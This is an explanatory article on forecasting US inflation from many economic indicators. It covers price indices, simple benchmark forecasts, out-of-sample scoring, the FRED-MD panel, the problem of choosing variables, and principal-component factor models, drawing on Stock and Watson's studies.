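# Forecasting inflation from many economic indicators: choosing variables, using judgement, and why central banks want rich data

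## What an inflation forecast is and how it is judged

Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises, and an inflation forecast estimates that rate for a future period, usually the next year or two. Central banks use these forecasts to set interest rates, and governments need them for budgets. Forecasters can draw on hundreds of published data series, from factory overtime to the price of crude oil, and economists have argued for decades over how many of those series improve the forecast. The argument is hard to follow without knowing which price index each forecaster was predicting, how far ahead, and which competing forecast theirs was judged against.

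### Prices and horizons

The most widely used US measure is the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks what urban consumers pay for a basket of goods and services. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Frequently Asked Questions*, staff record about 80,000 prices a month in more than 200 categories and weight each category by its share of household spending. The agency sets the average index level for 1982 to 1984 at 100, so a reading of 110 means prices have risen 10 per cent since then. A "core" index leaves out food and energy, whose prices vary a lot from month to month.

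The main alternative to the CPI is the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses for its 2 per cent inflation goal. Stock and Watson (1999), in *Forecasting Inflation*, note that the PCE index updates its weights as spending shifts, and that statisticians revise its past values but do not revise those of the CPI when their methods change.

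Forecasters usually write inflation over $h$ months, at an annual rate, as

$$\pi^h_t = \frac{1200}{h}\,\ln\frac{P_t}{P_{t-h}}$$

where $P_t$ is the price index in month $t$. The logarithm lets growth over successive months add up neatly, at the cost of a small discrepancy: the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rise in the CPI over the 12 months to December 2022 at 6.5 per cent, and the formula gives 6.3. The choice of $h$ matters much more. US prices rose 0.6 per cent in September 2026 and 0.4 per cent in October, as Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, reported. At annual rates those are 7.2 and 4.8 per cent, yet EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) gives a 12-month rate for September of only 3.7 per cent. (Nobody could calculate the 12-month rate for October. A government shutdown had interrupted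 price collection in 2025 and left no October figure to compare with.)

A forecast's horizon is the time from the date it is made to the end of the period it covers. Central banks care most about horizons of one to three years, because their main tool, the policy rate, affects inflation slowly. A higher rate makes loans more expensive almost at once, but households and firms cut their spending over the following quarters, and sellers slow their price increases later still. A central bank that waits until high inflation appears in the CPI is therefore too late to prevent it. Most published tests use horizons of one or two years, which Stock and Watson call "of policy relevance" in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, their survey of fifteen years of such tests.

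Statistics arrive late, so a forecaster must first estimate the current state of the economy, which economists call nowcasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) describes a further difficulty peculiar to central banks. Future inflation depends on future interest rates, so a central bank's forecast needs an assumption about its own behaviour. Some banks assume a constant rate, some use the path that financial markets expect, and some forecast their own decisions. If the assumption proves wrong, the forecast can miss even if the model is sound.

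### The simple forecasts

Economists start from a few equations, in which $\pi_t$ is the latest one-month inflation rate (annualised), $\Delta\pi_t$ is its change from the month before, $u_t$ is the unemployment rate, and $e$ is whatever the equation does not explain.

The **Phillips curve** relates inflation to how busy the economy is. In its basic forecasting form, with further lags left out,

$$\pi^{12}_{t+12} - \pi_t = a + b\,u_t + c\,\Delta\pi_t + e_{t+12}$$

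The forecaster estimates $a$, $b$ and $c$ from past data and expects $b$ to be negative, since low unemployment tends to push wages and prices up. Suppose $a = 2.5$ and $b = -0.5$, and inflation has been steady. The equation then predicts no change in inflation if unemployment is 5 per cent, and a rise of half a percentage point if it is 4 per cent. Economists call the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady, here 5 per cent, the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment). Alan Blinder, when he was vice chair of the Federal Reserve, called the Phillips curve the "clean little secret" of empirical macroeconomics.

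An **autoregression** forecasts inflation from its own past alone. It is the same equation without unemployment, which makes it a natural benchmark forecast, a simple forecast that a method must beat to show its worth:

$$\pi^{12}_{t+12} - \pi_t = a + c\,\Delta\pi_t + e_{t+12}$$

The **random-walk forecast** is simpler still. Inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last year:

$$\hat\pi^{12}_{t+12} = \pi^{12}_t$$

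The simplest forecast is that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. It has no estimation error because it has no parameters to estimate. It became the standard benchmark after Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, found that none of three sets of Phillips curve forecasts had beaten it over the previous fifteen years. Averaging over a whole year matters. Stock and Watson's 1999 tests included a "no change" forecast based on the latest monthly rate, which is very noisy, and it did much worse than every other method they compared.

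A more flexible benchmark, which Stock and Watson proposed in 2007, splits inflation into a slow trend $\tau_t$ and passing noise $\eta_t$:

$$\pi_t = \tau_t + \eta_t, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The forecast at every horizon is the current estimate of the trend. The typical sizes of $\eta_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ can change over time, so the estimate follows new data closely in some periods and barely moves in others. This is the unobserved components model with stochastic volatility (UC-SV).

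A **vector autoregression (VAR)** forecasts several series together, each from the past values of all of them:

$$y_t = k + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is a list of series, say inflation, unemployment and an interest rate, and the $A$s are tables of coefficients. To look a year ahead the forecaster runs the model forward month by month, feeding each forecast into the next. The Phillips curve equation instead jumps the twelve months in one step. (Economists call the two procedures iterated and direct forecasting.)

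The number of coefficients in a VAR grows quickly as series are added. With four lags, each equation has 13 coefficients if there are three series and 513 if there are 128. US monthly data going back to 1959 provide only about 800 observations for estimating them, so forecasters are interested in methods that compress many series into a few common factors or otherwise restrict the coefficients.

### Keeping score

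An equation can fit the past well and still forecast badly. Stock and Watson found an example of this in 1999. Phillips curves often include the relative price of food and energy and a marker for the price controls of the Nixon years. These variables are statistically significant over the full sample, but they made the forecasts worse because, for much of the period, a forecaster would have had too few data to estimate their effects. Researchers had also learned only in hindsight that these variables mattered.

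The usual remedy is a simulated out-of-sample test, in which the researcher forecasts past inflation using only earlier data. To forecast inflation from January 1980 to January 1981, for example, Stock and Watson chose the number of lags and estimated every coefficient on data up to January 1980. They repeated this for every month from January 1970 to September 1996, adding a month of data each time. Other researchers use a rolling window, such as the latest ten years, hoping that their forecasts will adapt faster when the economy changes.

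The result is a list of errors $e_1, \dots, e_N$, each the outcome minus the forecast. The root mean squared error (RMSE) condenses them into one number, in percentage points:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2}$$

An RMSE means little on its own because it depends on the period and the price index. The RMSE of Stock and Watson's unemployment-based forecasts fell by more than 40 per cent between 1970–83 and 1984–96, and over the whole period it was about a quarter smaller for PCE inflation than for the CPI. A low RMSE could therefore be due to a calm decade or a smoother index. Relative mean squared error deals with this by dividing a method's average squared error by the benchmark's for the same dates and index. A value below 1 means the method did better than the benchmark.

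Take four invented years, after a year in which inflation was 2.0 per cent:

| Year | Outcome | Random-walk forecast | Squared error | Method's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.49 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.96 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Average | | | 0.715 | | 0.590 |

The RMSE is 0.85 points for the random walk and 0.77 for the method. The relative mean squared error is 0.590 / 0.715, or 0.83. (Some papers report the ratio of the RMSEs instead, which here is 0.91, so it is worth checking which one a table contains.)

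The method was far closer in three of the four years, but its advantage looks modest because squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight. The miss in year 4 makes up 95 per cent of the method's total squared error. Without that year the ratio would be 0.12. Real tests have many more than four forecasts, but one turbulent episode can still decide which method has the lower error.

A ratio of 0.83 may also be due to chance. Statistical tests estimate how likely a gap that large would be if the two methods were equally accurate. The best known is Diebold and Mariano's test from 1995. Coroneo warns that such tests can mislead when there are few forecasts.

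### Data as they stood at the time

Today's data file, cut off at January 1980, differs from the data a forecaster had that month. Some of the figures had not yet come out, and statisticians have since revised many of the others. This is a fairly small problem for inflation itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the seasonally adjusted CPI for up to five years, but Coroneo judges revisions to be a much smaller problem for inflation than for growth in GDP (gross domestic product, the economy's total output).

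The predictors are more of a problem. The output gap, a popular measure of how busy the economy is, is the difference between actual output and an estimate of what the economy can sustain. Estimates of the gap change when GDP is revised. They also change as time passes, because many methods for estimating sustainable output use data from after the date in question as well as before it. For example, it is easier to tell whether the economy was overheating in 1973 once one knows how it grew in 1975. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden found that many versions of the gap appeared quite useful for predicting inflation when calculated in hindsight. When they repeated the exercise out of sample, with the gaps a forecaster could have calculated at the time, they found this predictive ability "mostly illusory".

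A stricter test uses real-time data, the figures as they stood when the forecast was due. The St. Louis Fed's *Archival FRED* stores these old versions of economic series, known as vintages. The researcher must still choose which vintage of the outcome to compare the forecast with, and for heavily revised series that choice can change the score.

Forecasts recorded at the time do not need to be reconstructed, and two collections of them appear throughout the literature. The Greenbook, called the Tealbook since 2010, is the internal forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings, and it becomes public after about five years. The Survey of Professional Forecasters polls forecasters, mostly in private business, in the second month of each quarter (Stevanović, 2026, *Who Saw It Coming?*).

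### A standard panel: FRED-MD

Researchers who want to test methods on many series need a panel, a collection of series observed over the same months. Until the mid-2010s, many took their data from a commercial database whose licence forbade sharing it, so outsiders often could not check the results. McCracken and Ng (2015) introduced a free replacement, *FRED-MD*, with 134 monthly US series starting in January 1959. Data specialists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keep it up to date.

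The contents of FRED-MD change a little over time. The St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD* records the addition of a stock-market volatility series in 2015 and the removal of seven business-survey series in June 2016, at the request of the institute that produces them. That left 128 series, the number most papers quote. *Localizing Mean Shifts in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models* (2026) uses 126. The vintages on the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page go back to August 1999, which allows real-time tests on the whole panel from that date.

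The series fall into eight groups. The counts below are those at the launch.

| Group | Series | An example | Its usual transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 17 | Industrial production | Monthly growth |
| Labour market | 32 | Unemployment rate | Monthly change |
| Housing | 10 | Housing starts | Logarithm |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 14 | Retail sales | Monthly growth |
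| Money and credit | 14 | M2 money stock | Change in monthly growth |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | 10-year Treasury rate | Monthly change |
| Prices | 21 | CPI, all items | Change in monthly growth |
| Stock market | 4 | S&P 500 index | Monthly growth |

The series are transformed because most of the statistical methods assume that a series fluctuates around a stable average, whereas some, such as the CPI, have climbed for decades. McCracken and Ng assign each series one of seven codes, which stand for the series itself, its change, the change in that change, its logarithm, the change in its logarithm (roughly the growth rate), the change in that growth rate, and, for one series of bank reserves, the change in the ordinary percentage growth rate. Interest-rate spreads, such as the gap between the 10-year Treasury rate and the Federal Reserve's policy rate, are left unchanged. Before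 extracting common factors, researchers also rescale each series to have an average of zero and the same typical variation, so that a series measured in thousands of workers does not outweigh one measured in percentage points.

If prices rise 0.3 per cent in one month and 0.6 per cent in the next, the transformed CPI for the second month is about 0.3, the change in the monthly inflation rate. This transformation assumes that inflation has no fixed level to return to. That assumption was reasonable for the 1970s, but arguably poor for the long period when inflation stayed near 2 per cent.

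## Why economic theory does not settle which series to use

A forecaster using FRED-MD must decide which of its 128 series to include in the equation, how many past months of each to use, and whether to use a series as published, as a growth rate or as a deviation from its trend. This is the variable-selection problem. Economic theory gives reasons why certain kinds of series should matter for inflation, but each kind includes dozens of candidates, and theory seldom gives a reason to prefer one of them.

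### Five categories and their candidates

| Category | Why it should matter | Some of the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Economic activity | Busy firms can charge more, and scarce workers can ask for more | Unemployment, capacity utilisation (the share of factory capacity in use), payrolls, new orders, housing starts |
| Labour costs | Firms pass higher wages on to customers | Hourly earnings in manufacturing or construction |
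| Money and credit | In the quantity theory of money, growth in the money supply determines inflation in the long run | M1, M2, M3, bank reserves, business loans |
| Import and commodity prices | Materials and foreign goods are part of firms' costs | Oil, metals, crude materials, exchange rates |
| Expectations | Lenders want compensation for the inflation they expect | Gaps between long and short interest rates, surveys |

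The right-hand column could be far longer. Stock and Watson's data for their 1999 study include 16 versions of industrial production, from durable consumer goods to mining, and 14 counts of employees on payrolls. A forecaster may be sure that a slack economy lowers inflation and still not know whether to count factory workers or all workers.

How a series is transformed can matter as much as which series is used. Industrial production can enter the equation as monthly growth or as a gap, its distance from an estimated trend. Stock and Watson used both to forecast CPI inflation a year ahead and divided the mean squared errors by those of the Phillips curve based on unemployment. For 1970–83 the ratio was 1.00 with growth and 1.11 with the gap. For 1984–96 it was 1.09 with growth and 0.91 with the gap, so a forecaster who chose growth based on the first period would have had larger errors in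 the second than one who chose the gap. The choice was still open twenty years later, when *Slack and Cyclically Sensitive Inflation* (Stock and Watson, 2019) measured slack by year-over-year changes in activity, or with a filter that keeps only fluctuations of a certain length, instead of by gaps.

Lags further multiply the number of candidates. A panel of 128 series has 1,536 possible predictors if the latest twelve monthly values of each series are included. Researchers do not agree on the panel either. Boivin and Ng (2006) list studies that used about 150, 400, 447 and 479 series.

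### Using every series

Why not include everything and leave the sorting to the estimation? Suppose inflation really does depend on $n$ predictors, plus an unpredictable part $\varepsilon$ with variance $s^2$:

$$\pi = b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n + \varepsilon$$

The forecaster does not know the coefficients and estimates them from $T$ past observations by least squares, which picks the values that make the squared errors over those observations as small as possible. Writing $\hat b_i$ for the estimates, the error in the next forecast is

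$$\pi - \hat\pi = \varepsilon + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - \hat b_i)\,x_i$$

Nobody could avoid $\varepsilon$. The sum is the cost of estimation. It grows with the number of coefficients, because each estimate picks up some of the noise in the past data along with the real pattern. This is overfitting. If the predictors are normally distributed with known averages and the observations are independent, the expected squared error is

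$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{n}{T-n-1}\right)$$

Twenty years of monthly data give $T = 240$. With three predictors, the fraction is 3/236 and the expected squared error is about $1.01s^2$, nearly as good as knowing the true coefficients. With 120 predictors, the fraction is 120/119 and the expected squared error is about $2.01s^2$, roughly double, even though all 120 belong in the equation.

| Predictors | Squared error on the past data | Expected squared error of the next forecast | Share of variance needed to break even |
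|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.99s^2$ | $1.01s^2$ | 1% |
| 30 | $0.88s^2$ | $1.14s^2$ | 13% |
| 60 | $0.75s^2$ | $1.34s^2$ | 25% |
| 120 | $0.50s^2$ | $2.01s^2$ | 50% |
| 200 | $0.17s^2$ | $6.13s^2$ | 84% |

Overfitting is easy to miss because the equation fits the past better even as its forecasts get worse. With 120 predictors, the squared error on past data is a quarter of what the forecaster should expect next time. The last column compares using the predictors with ignoring them and forecasting average inflation. Together, the predictors must account for a share $n/(T-1)$ of inflation's variance before they are worth including, which is half for 120 predictors.

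The formula understates the difficulty of real forecasting. Twelve-month inflation rates for neighbouring months share eleven months of price changes, so 240 monthly observations cover only 20 separate years. A longer history helps if the economy of the 1960s is still a guide to the present one. But even with 800 independent observations, a regression on four monthly values of each of 128 series would have an expected squared error of $2.78s^2$.

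### Searching for the best few

The forecaster could instead try many small equations and keep the one that fits best. A panel of 128 series has $2^{128}$ subsets, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need some $10^{22}$ years. Allowing at most three series per equation cuts the number to about 350,000, which is easy to compute. But the best-fitting equation out of 350,000 will fit well partly by luck. Stock and Watson considered a similar search of more than a million equations over their own indicators and rejected it as "statistically suspect".

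Testing the series one at a time runs into a similar problem. A useless series has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test at the 5 per cent level. If all 128 series were useless, about six would pass on average ($128 \times 0.05 = 6.4$), and if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 99.9 per cent. Each series that passed would look useful, and an economist could probably think of a reason for it afterwards.

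Useful series can also fail. Consider one that truly explains 1 per cent of the variance of inflation. With 240 observations it is worth including, since the break-even share for a single predictor is only 0.4 per cent, but it would pass the test about one time in three. A stricter test would let through fewer useless series and throw out even more of the weak but useful ones. (Later methods such as the lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, search in a more disciplined way.)

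A simulated out-of-sample test gives some protection against choosing a series that fit the past by luck, because such a series tends to forecast poorly. But a researcher who tests 189 series this way and keeps the best may still choose some that forecast well by chance. Stock and Watson admitted this about their own results, and warned that some of their best individual indicators might do worse after the sample ended.

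### The contest of 1999

Those results are still worth examining because Stock and Watson tested series from every category under the same rules. They started with the unemployment-based Phillips curve, then replaced unemployment with one other series at a time and forecast inflation a year ahead. The table gives each version's mean squared error relative to that of the unemployment version.

| Series used in place of unemployment | CPI 1970–83 | CPI 1984–96 | PCE 1970–83 | PCE 1984–96 |
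|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (autoregression) | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Capacity utilisation | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales (gap) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Building permits | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Hourly earnings in manufacturing | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| M2 growth | 1.29 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 10-year minus 3-month interest rate | 1.10 | 1.68 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
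| Purchasing managers' commodity prices | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Dollar exchange rate | 1.33 | 1.94 | 1.32 | 1.66 |
| Index of 61 activity series | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Index of all the series | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Unemployment greatly improved forecasts only for the CPI in the 1970s and early 1980s. In the other three columns, an autoregression with no indicator did about as well. Capacity utilisation and sales beat unemployment in every column, but mostly by margins no larger than the statistical uncertainty.

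The other categories did worse. The results for hourly earnings are identical to those for the autoregression, so wages added nothing to what past inflation already showed. M2 improved forecasts slightly in the later period but worsened them in the earlier one. In their survey of Phillips curve forecasts, Stock and Watson did not follow a money-based model, because such models had performed so poorly that they played a negligible role in research and in practice. After 1984, forecasts using the gap between long and short interest rates had squared errors more than 50 per cent larger than those using unemployment.

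The index of activity series did best overall. It is their first principal component, roughly the weighted average that captures as much as possible of their common movement. Stock and Watson found that it swung more over the business cycle than unemployment and turned several months earlier. Its RMSE for CPI inflation was 2.0 percentage points against 2.4 for unemployment in the first period, and 1.3 against 1.4 in the second. The later gain is small, and the ratio of 0.88 is only about one standard error below 1. Combining the two forecasts gives more favourable evidence, because the weighted average that would have been most accurate in 1984–96 puts three-quarters of the weight on the index, clearly more than zero. Adding money or interest rates to the index did not improve the CPI forecasts.

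Accounts of the study disagree about how many series went into this index. The ratios above come from the working paper of March 1999, whose abstract gives 61 activity indicators. The abstract of the article that Stock and Watson published that October describes an index "based on 168 economic indicators", but the Chicago Fed, which publishes a similar index every month, puts the number in the article at 85. *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (Stock and Watson, 2003) also counts 85 activity series in the published index, and 167 candidate indicators in the whole study. The index therefore seems to have grown from 61 series to 85 between the two versions, and the 168 is probably the full panel, made up of the 167 candidates plus unemployment.

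### Indicators that stop working

The 2003 article is mostly about asset prices, such as interest rates, share prices, exchange rates and gold. These are attractive predictors because they are available immediately, need no revision and depend on what investors expect. Stock and Watson collected up to 43 series for each of seven rich countries, including some measures of activity, wages and money for comparison. They tested whether adding each series to an autoregression would have improved the forecasts in 1971–84, and whether it would have done so again in 1985–99.

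An indicator's success in one period hardly helped predict its success in the next. For US inflation a year ahead, commodity price growth had a relative mean squared error of 0.79 in the first period and 1.26 in the second. In Canada, the figures were 1.12 and 0.91. The short-term interest rate cut the squared error by 32 per cent in France before 1985 but forecast poorly there afterwards.

These examples are typical. The authors looked at 211 combinations of an asset price, a country and a measure of inflation:

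| | Beat the autoregression in 1971–84 | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Beat it in 1985–99** | 6% | 29% |
| **Did not** | 18% | 46% |

A quarter of the combinations beat the benchmark in the first period and about 36 per cent did in the second. If the two results were independent, 9 per cent would have beaten it in both, but 6 per cent did. A forecaster in 1985 who kept only the asset prices with a good record would have done no better than one who chose them at random. Among all predictors, including measures of activity, 11 per cent beat the benchmark in both periods, against an expected 10 per cent.

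False discoveries cannot fully explain why series that once predicted inflation later stop doing so. When Stock and Watson tested each predictor of inflation on the full sample, 40 per cent were significant at the 5 per cent level, eight times as many as chance would produce. But 77 per cent of the relations failed a test of whether their coefficients had stayed constant, and predictors that passed the first test were about as likely to fail the second as those that did not.

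The authors also simulated artificial economies in which every relation was stable, to see how much the error ratios would change between the two periods by chance alone. The middle half of the changes spanned 0.12 in the simulations and 0.34 in the real data, which here covered forecasts of output as well as inflation. Many of the relations were therefore probably real for a while and then changed.

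Activity measures were the only group that usually improved on the autoregression, and even they failed to in some countries and periods. In their survey, Stock and Watson found that US Phillips curves lost to forecasts from past inflation in the mid-1990s but beat them in the late 1990s. Armah and Swanson (2010) found that macroeconomic indicators did best in calm periods and that interest-rate spreads improved the forecasts in volatile ones. This pattern might help forecasters choose variables, but only if they know which kind of period is coming.

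### Would better theory shorten the list?

An economist might reply that these problems come from feeding series into a computer indiscriminately, and that a good enough theory would leave only a handful of predictors to consider. The 1999 results lend this some support. Economists had theoretical reasons to expect measures of economic activity to be useful, and that category gave the best forecasts. An index built only from activity series also did about as well as one built from all the series, so a forecaster who had trusted the theory and discarded the others would have lost little accuracy.

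Theories that make sharper predictions have a much worse record. The case for using interest-rate spreads to forecast inflation rests on two standard ideas. The first, from Irving Fisher, is that a nominal interest rate equals the real rate (the return after inflation) plus expected inflation. The second is that a long-term rate reflects the short-term rates investors expect in future. Together they imply that a widening gap between long and short rates should often mean that investors expect inflation to rise. In their 2003 review of the literature, Stock and Watson found that the spread added little once the equation included past inflation. In a study they cite by Sharon Kozicki, it remained significant for inflation a year ahead in only two of ten countries. Stock and Watson concluded that the variables with the clearest theoretical justification "often have scant empirical predictive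 content".

Those equations may have applied the theory too crudely. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) applied it more carefully, with models that draw on interest rates at many maturities and rule out riskless profits from trading across them. Surveys that asked people what inflation they expected still gave better forecasts. This is good evidence that expectations are a useful kind of variable, but it doesn't show which information the people surveyed were using.

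Economists can also reconcile a theory with a failed forecast without making the theory more useful for the next one. In the 1990s the US Phillips curve predicted rising inflation while actual inflation was steady or falling. Many economists concluded that the NAIRU had fallen, which was sensible given how the labour market had changed. But a forecaster needs to know where the NAIRU is now, and the estimates are too imprecise to help much. Stock and Watson make the more general point that explaining why a relation broke down is much easier than knowing beforehand that it will.

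Economic theory also predicts that a good indicator will stop working once the central bank responds to it. Suppose low unemployment pushes up inflation, and the central bank knows it. Whenever unemployment falls, the bank raises interest rates enough to bring expected inflation back to its target. Inflation then stays near the target whatever unemployment does, and the remaining misses come from surprises that no indicator could have revealed. A regression on data from those years would show that unemployment does not predict inflation, so a forecaster would drop it. But unemployment would still affect inflation, and the relationship would reappear in the data if the bank stopped responding.

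In their survey, Stock and Watson consider a forecaster who learns that the economy is about to fall into recession, with unemployment jumping by two percentage points next quarter. Most of the formal evidence since the mid-1980s implies that the forecaster should not change their inflation forecast. Stock and Watson suspected that a working forecaster would lower it anyway, and thought there were reasons that might justify doing so.

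## How many series are compressed into a few common factors

The most accurate index in Stock and Watson's 1999 comparison was a first principal component, a single series calculated from dozens of measures of activity. Forecasters have since applied the same idea to whole panels. They estimate a few common factors, which are movements that many of the 128 series share, and forecast inflation from those factors instead of choosing among the series.

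### Factors, indexes and causes

When a recession starts, factories cut hours, firms stop hiring and orders fall, so dozens of series drop within a few months of each other. A common factor is a variable that represents a shared movement of this kind. Nobody can observe it directly, whereas anyone can calculate an index such as the S&P 500 from published prices. (The first principal component is an index too. It serves as an estimate of the factor, and like any estimate it contains some error.)

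A factor need not be the cause of the movements it summarises. Employment and orders might fall together because banks stopped lending or because households became worried, and the factor could look the same either way. Some macroeconomic theories hold that a few underlying shocks move most series, and Bernanke and Boivin, in *Monetary Policy in a Data-Rich Environment*, mention such theories as a possible motivation for factor models. But a forecaster can use the factors without believing any of these theories.

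The model has two equations. One describes the panel. Each standardised series $x_i$ equals the factors multiplied by that series' loadings, plus noise of its own:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_{i1}F_{1t} + \dots + \lambda_{ir}F_{rt} + e_{it}$$

The loading $\lambda_{ij}$ measures how strongly series $i$ moves with factor $j$. Payrolls and housing starts might both have large loadings on a factor for activity, while a strike at one carmaker would go into the noise of a few series. The other equation relates future inflation to the factors (further lags left out):

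$$\pi^{12}_{t+12} - \pi_t = a + b_1F_{1t} + \dots + b_rF_{rt} + c\,\Delta\pi_t + \varepsilon_{t+12}$$

This is the forecasting Phillips curve with factors in place of unemployment. With three factors it has five coefficients, compared with 130 if all 128 series entered separately. The smaller model relies on the strong assumption that the series help to predict inflation only through the factors. If copper prices contained information about inflation that no other series shared, the model would treat it as noise.

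### From the panel to a forecast

Stock and Watson, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), forecast the CPI and seven other US variables from a panel of 215 monthly series. For the first forecast, made as if in January 1970, they went through these steps:

1. They took logarithms of most series that were not already rates or percentages, and then the monthly change in most series.
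2. They standardised each series to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, using only data up to January 1970.
3. They deleted values more than ten interquartile ranges from the median, which usually came from typing errors or strikes. (The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values.)
4. They extracted the principal components of the whole table.
5. They chose how many components to keep and how many lags of inflation to add.
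6. They regressed the change in inflation on the components observed a year earlier. The last usable starting month was January 1969, because the year after it had just ended.
7. They put the January 1970 values of the components into the estimated equation.

They then moved on to February 1970 and repeated every step, including the standardisation. They used the revised figures available in May 1999, so this was a simulated out-of-sample test but not a real-time one.

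Step 4 needs more explanation. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the series that has the largest possible variance, given that the squares of the weights add up to one. Take three standardised series, each pair of which has a correlation of 0.6. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the variance of the weighted sum is

$$1 + 2(0.6)(w_1w_2 + w_1w_3 + w_2w_3) = 0.4 + 0.6\,(w_1+w_2+w_3)^2$$

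The variance is largest when the sum of the weights is largest, which happens when they are equal, at $1/\sqrt3$ or 0.577 each. It is then $0.4 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$. Three standardised series have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.2/3, or 73 per cent, of it. The other two account for 13 per cent each. In a month when the series are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations above their averages, the first component is $0.577 \times 3.0 = 1.73$.

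Compression also reduces noise. Suppose one factor with a variance of 1 produces those correlations. Each series is then $\sqrt{0.6}\,F$ plus independent noise with a variance of 0.4. Averaging $N$ series leaves the factor's contribution unchanged, but the noises partly cancel. If each has variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\right) = \frac{N\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

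The factor accounts for 60 per cent of the variance of a single series, 82 per cent of the variance of an average of three, 94 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few dozen series. (The 73 per cent in the example is more than the 60 per cent that is truly common because, with so few series, the first component also picks up some of their noise.)

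### Gaps and quarterly figures

Ordinary principal components need a complete table, but real panels have missing values. Only 149 of Stock and Watson's 215 series covered the full period. To include the rest, they used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between filling in the missing values and estimating the factors. The forecaster can start by setting every missing value to zero, the average of a standardised series. The principal components of the completed table give a first estimate of the factors and loadings. The forecaster uses these to re-estimate the missing values, extracts the components again, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

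The same method can handle a quarterly series by treating it as a monthly series with only the quarterly average known. Suppose the published figure is 0.9 and the factors imply 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three months. Those average 0.5, so the method adds 0.4 to each, giving 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, before the next round. Bernanke and Boivin used the EM algorithm on a real-time panel of 78 monthly and quarterly series, some of which started late or ended early. They added data only once it had been published, so fourth-quarter GDP, for example, did not enter their panel until February.

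### How many factors to keep

Stock and Watson chose the number of factors with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs the fit of the forecasting equation against its size. The forecaster picks the number of predictors $k$ that makes

$$\ln \hat\sigma^2_k + k\,\frac{\ln T}{T}$$

as small as possible, where $\hat\sigma^2_k$ is the average squared error on the $T$ past observations. With 240 observations the penalty is 0.023 per predictor, so another factor is worth adding if it cuts the squared error by more than about 2.3 per cent. The components already come in order of the variance they carry, which makes the search short. In the version with up to twelve factors and six lags of inflation, there were only 84 equations to compare.

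It is also possible to estimate how many factors the panel contains, ignoring inflation. A criterion devised by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Serena Ng does this by minimising

$$\ln V_k + k\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\ln\min(N,T)$$

where $V_k$ is the average squared noise left in the $N$ series after removing $k$ factors. For 128 series and 240 months, a further factor must reduce that noise by about 5.6 per cent.

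These approaches can give very different answers. Bernanke and Boivin found more than twelve factors with the Bai–Ng criterion but used three, and report that any number from three to six gave similar results. They suggest that part of the discrepancy comes from lags, since the criterion counts a factor and its value two months ago as separate factors. Using too few factors can make forecasts much less accurate. When Stock and Watson forecast industrial production a year ahead, the relative mean squared error was 0.94 with one factor, 0.62 with two and 0.55 with three. In 2016, a century after statisticians began using factor analysis, Owen and Wang still called the choice of number "problematic" in *Bi-Cross-Validation for Factor Analysis*.

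### What the theory guarantees

A forecaster has to estimate both the factors and the coefficients $b$, which adds two sources of error that knowing the true values would avoid. In *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002), Stock and Watson proved that under certain conditions both errors disappear as the number of series and the number of months grow without limit, regardless of which grows faster.

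Under fairly mild conditions, the estimated factors converge to the true ones, apart from their sign, and the forecast converges to the one that could be made if the true factors and coefficients were known. Every factor must affect a substantial part of the panel, and the factors must fluctuate around a stable level. The noise in each series may persist over time, but it must be at most weakly correlated across series. Ordinary regression would also have to work in the forecasting equation if the factors were observed. The result still holds if the loadings drift slightly, as long as large groups of series do not shift together.

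But even a forecast made with the true factors and coefficients might predict inflation badly. If the factors had nothing to do with future inflation, every $b$ would be zero and the theorem would still hold. The proof also assumes that the coefficients in the forecasting equation are fixed. The instability that Stock and Watson themselves found in 2003 makes this assumption doubtful.

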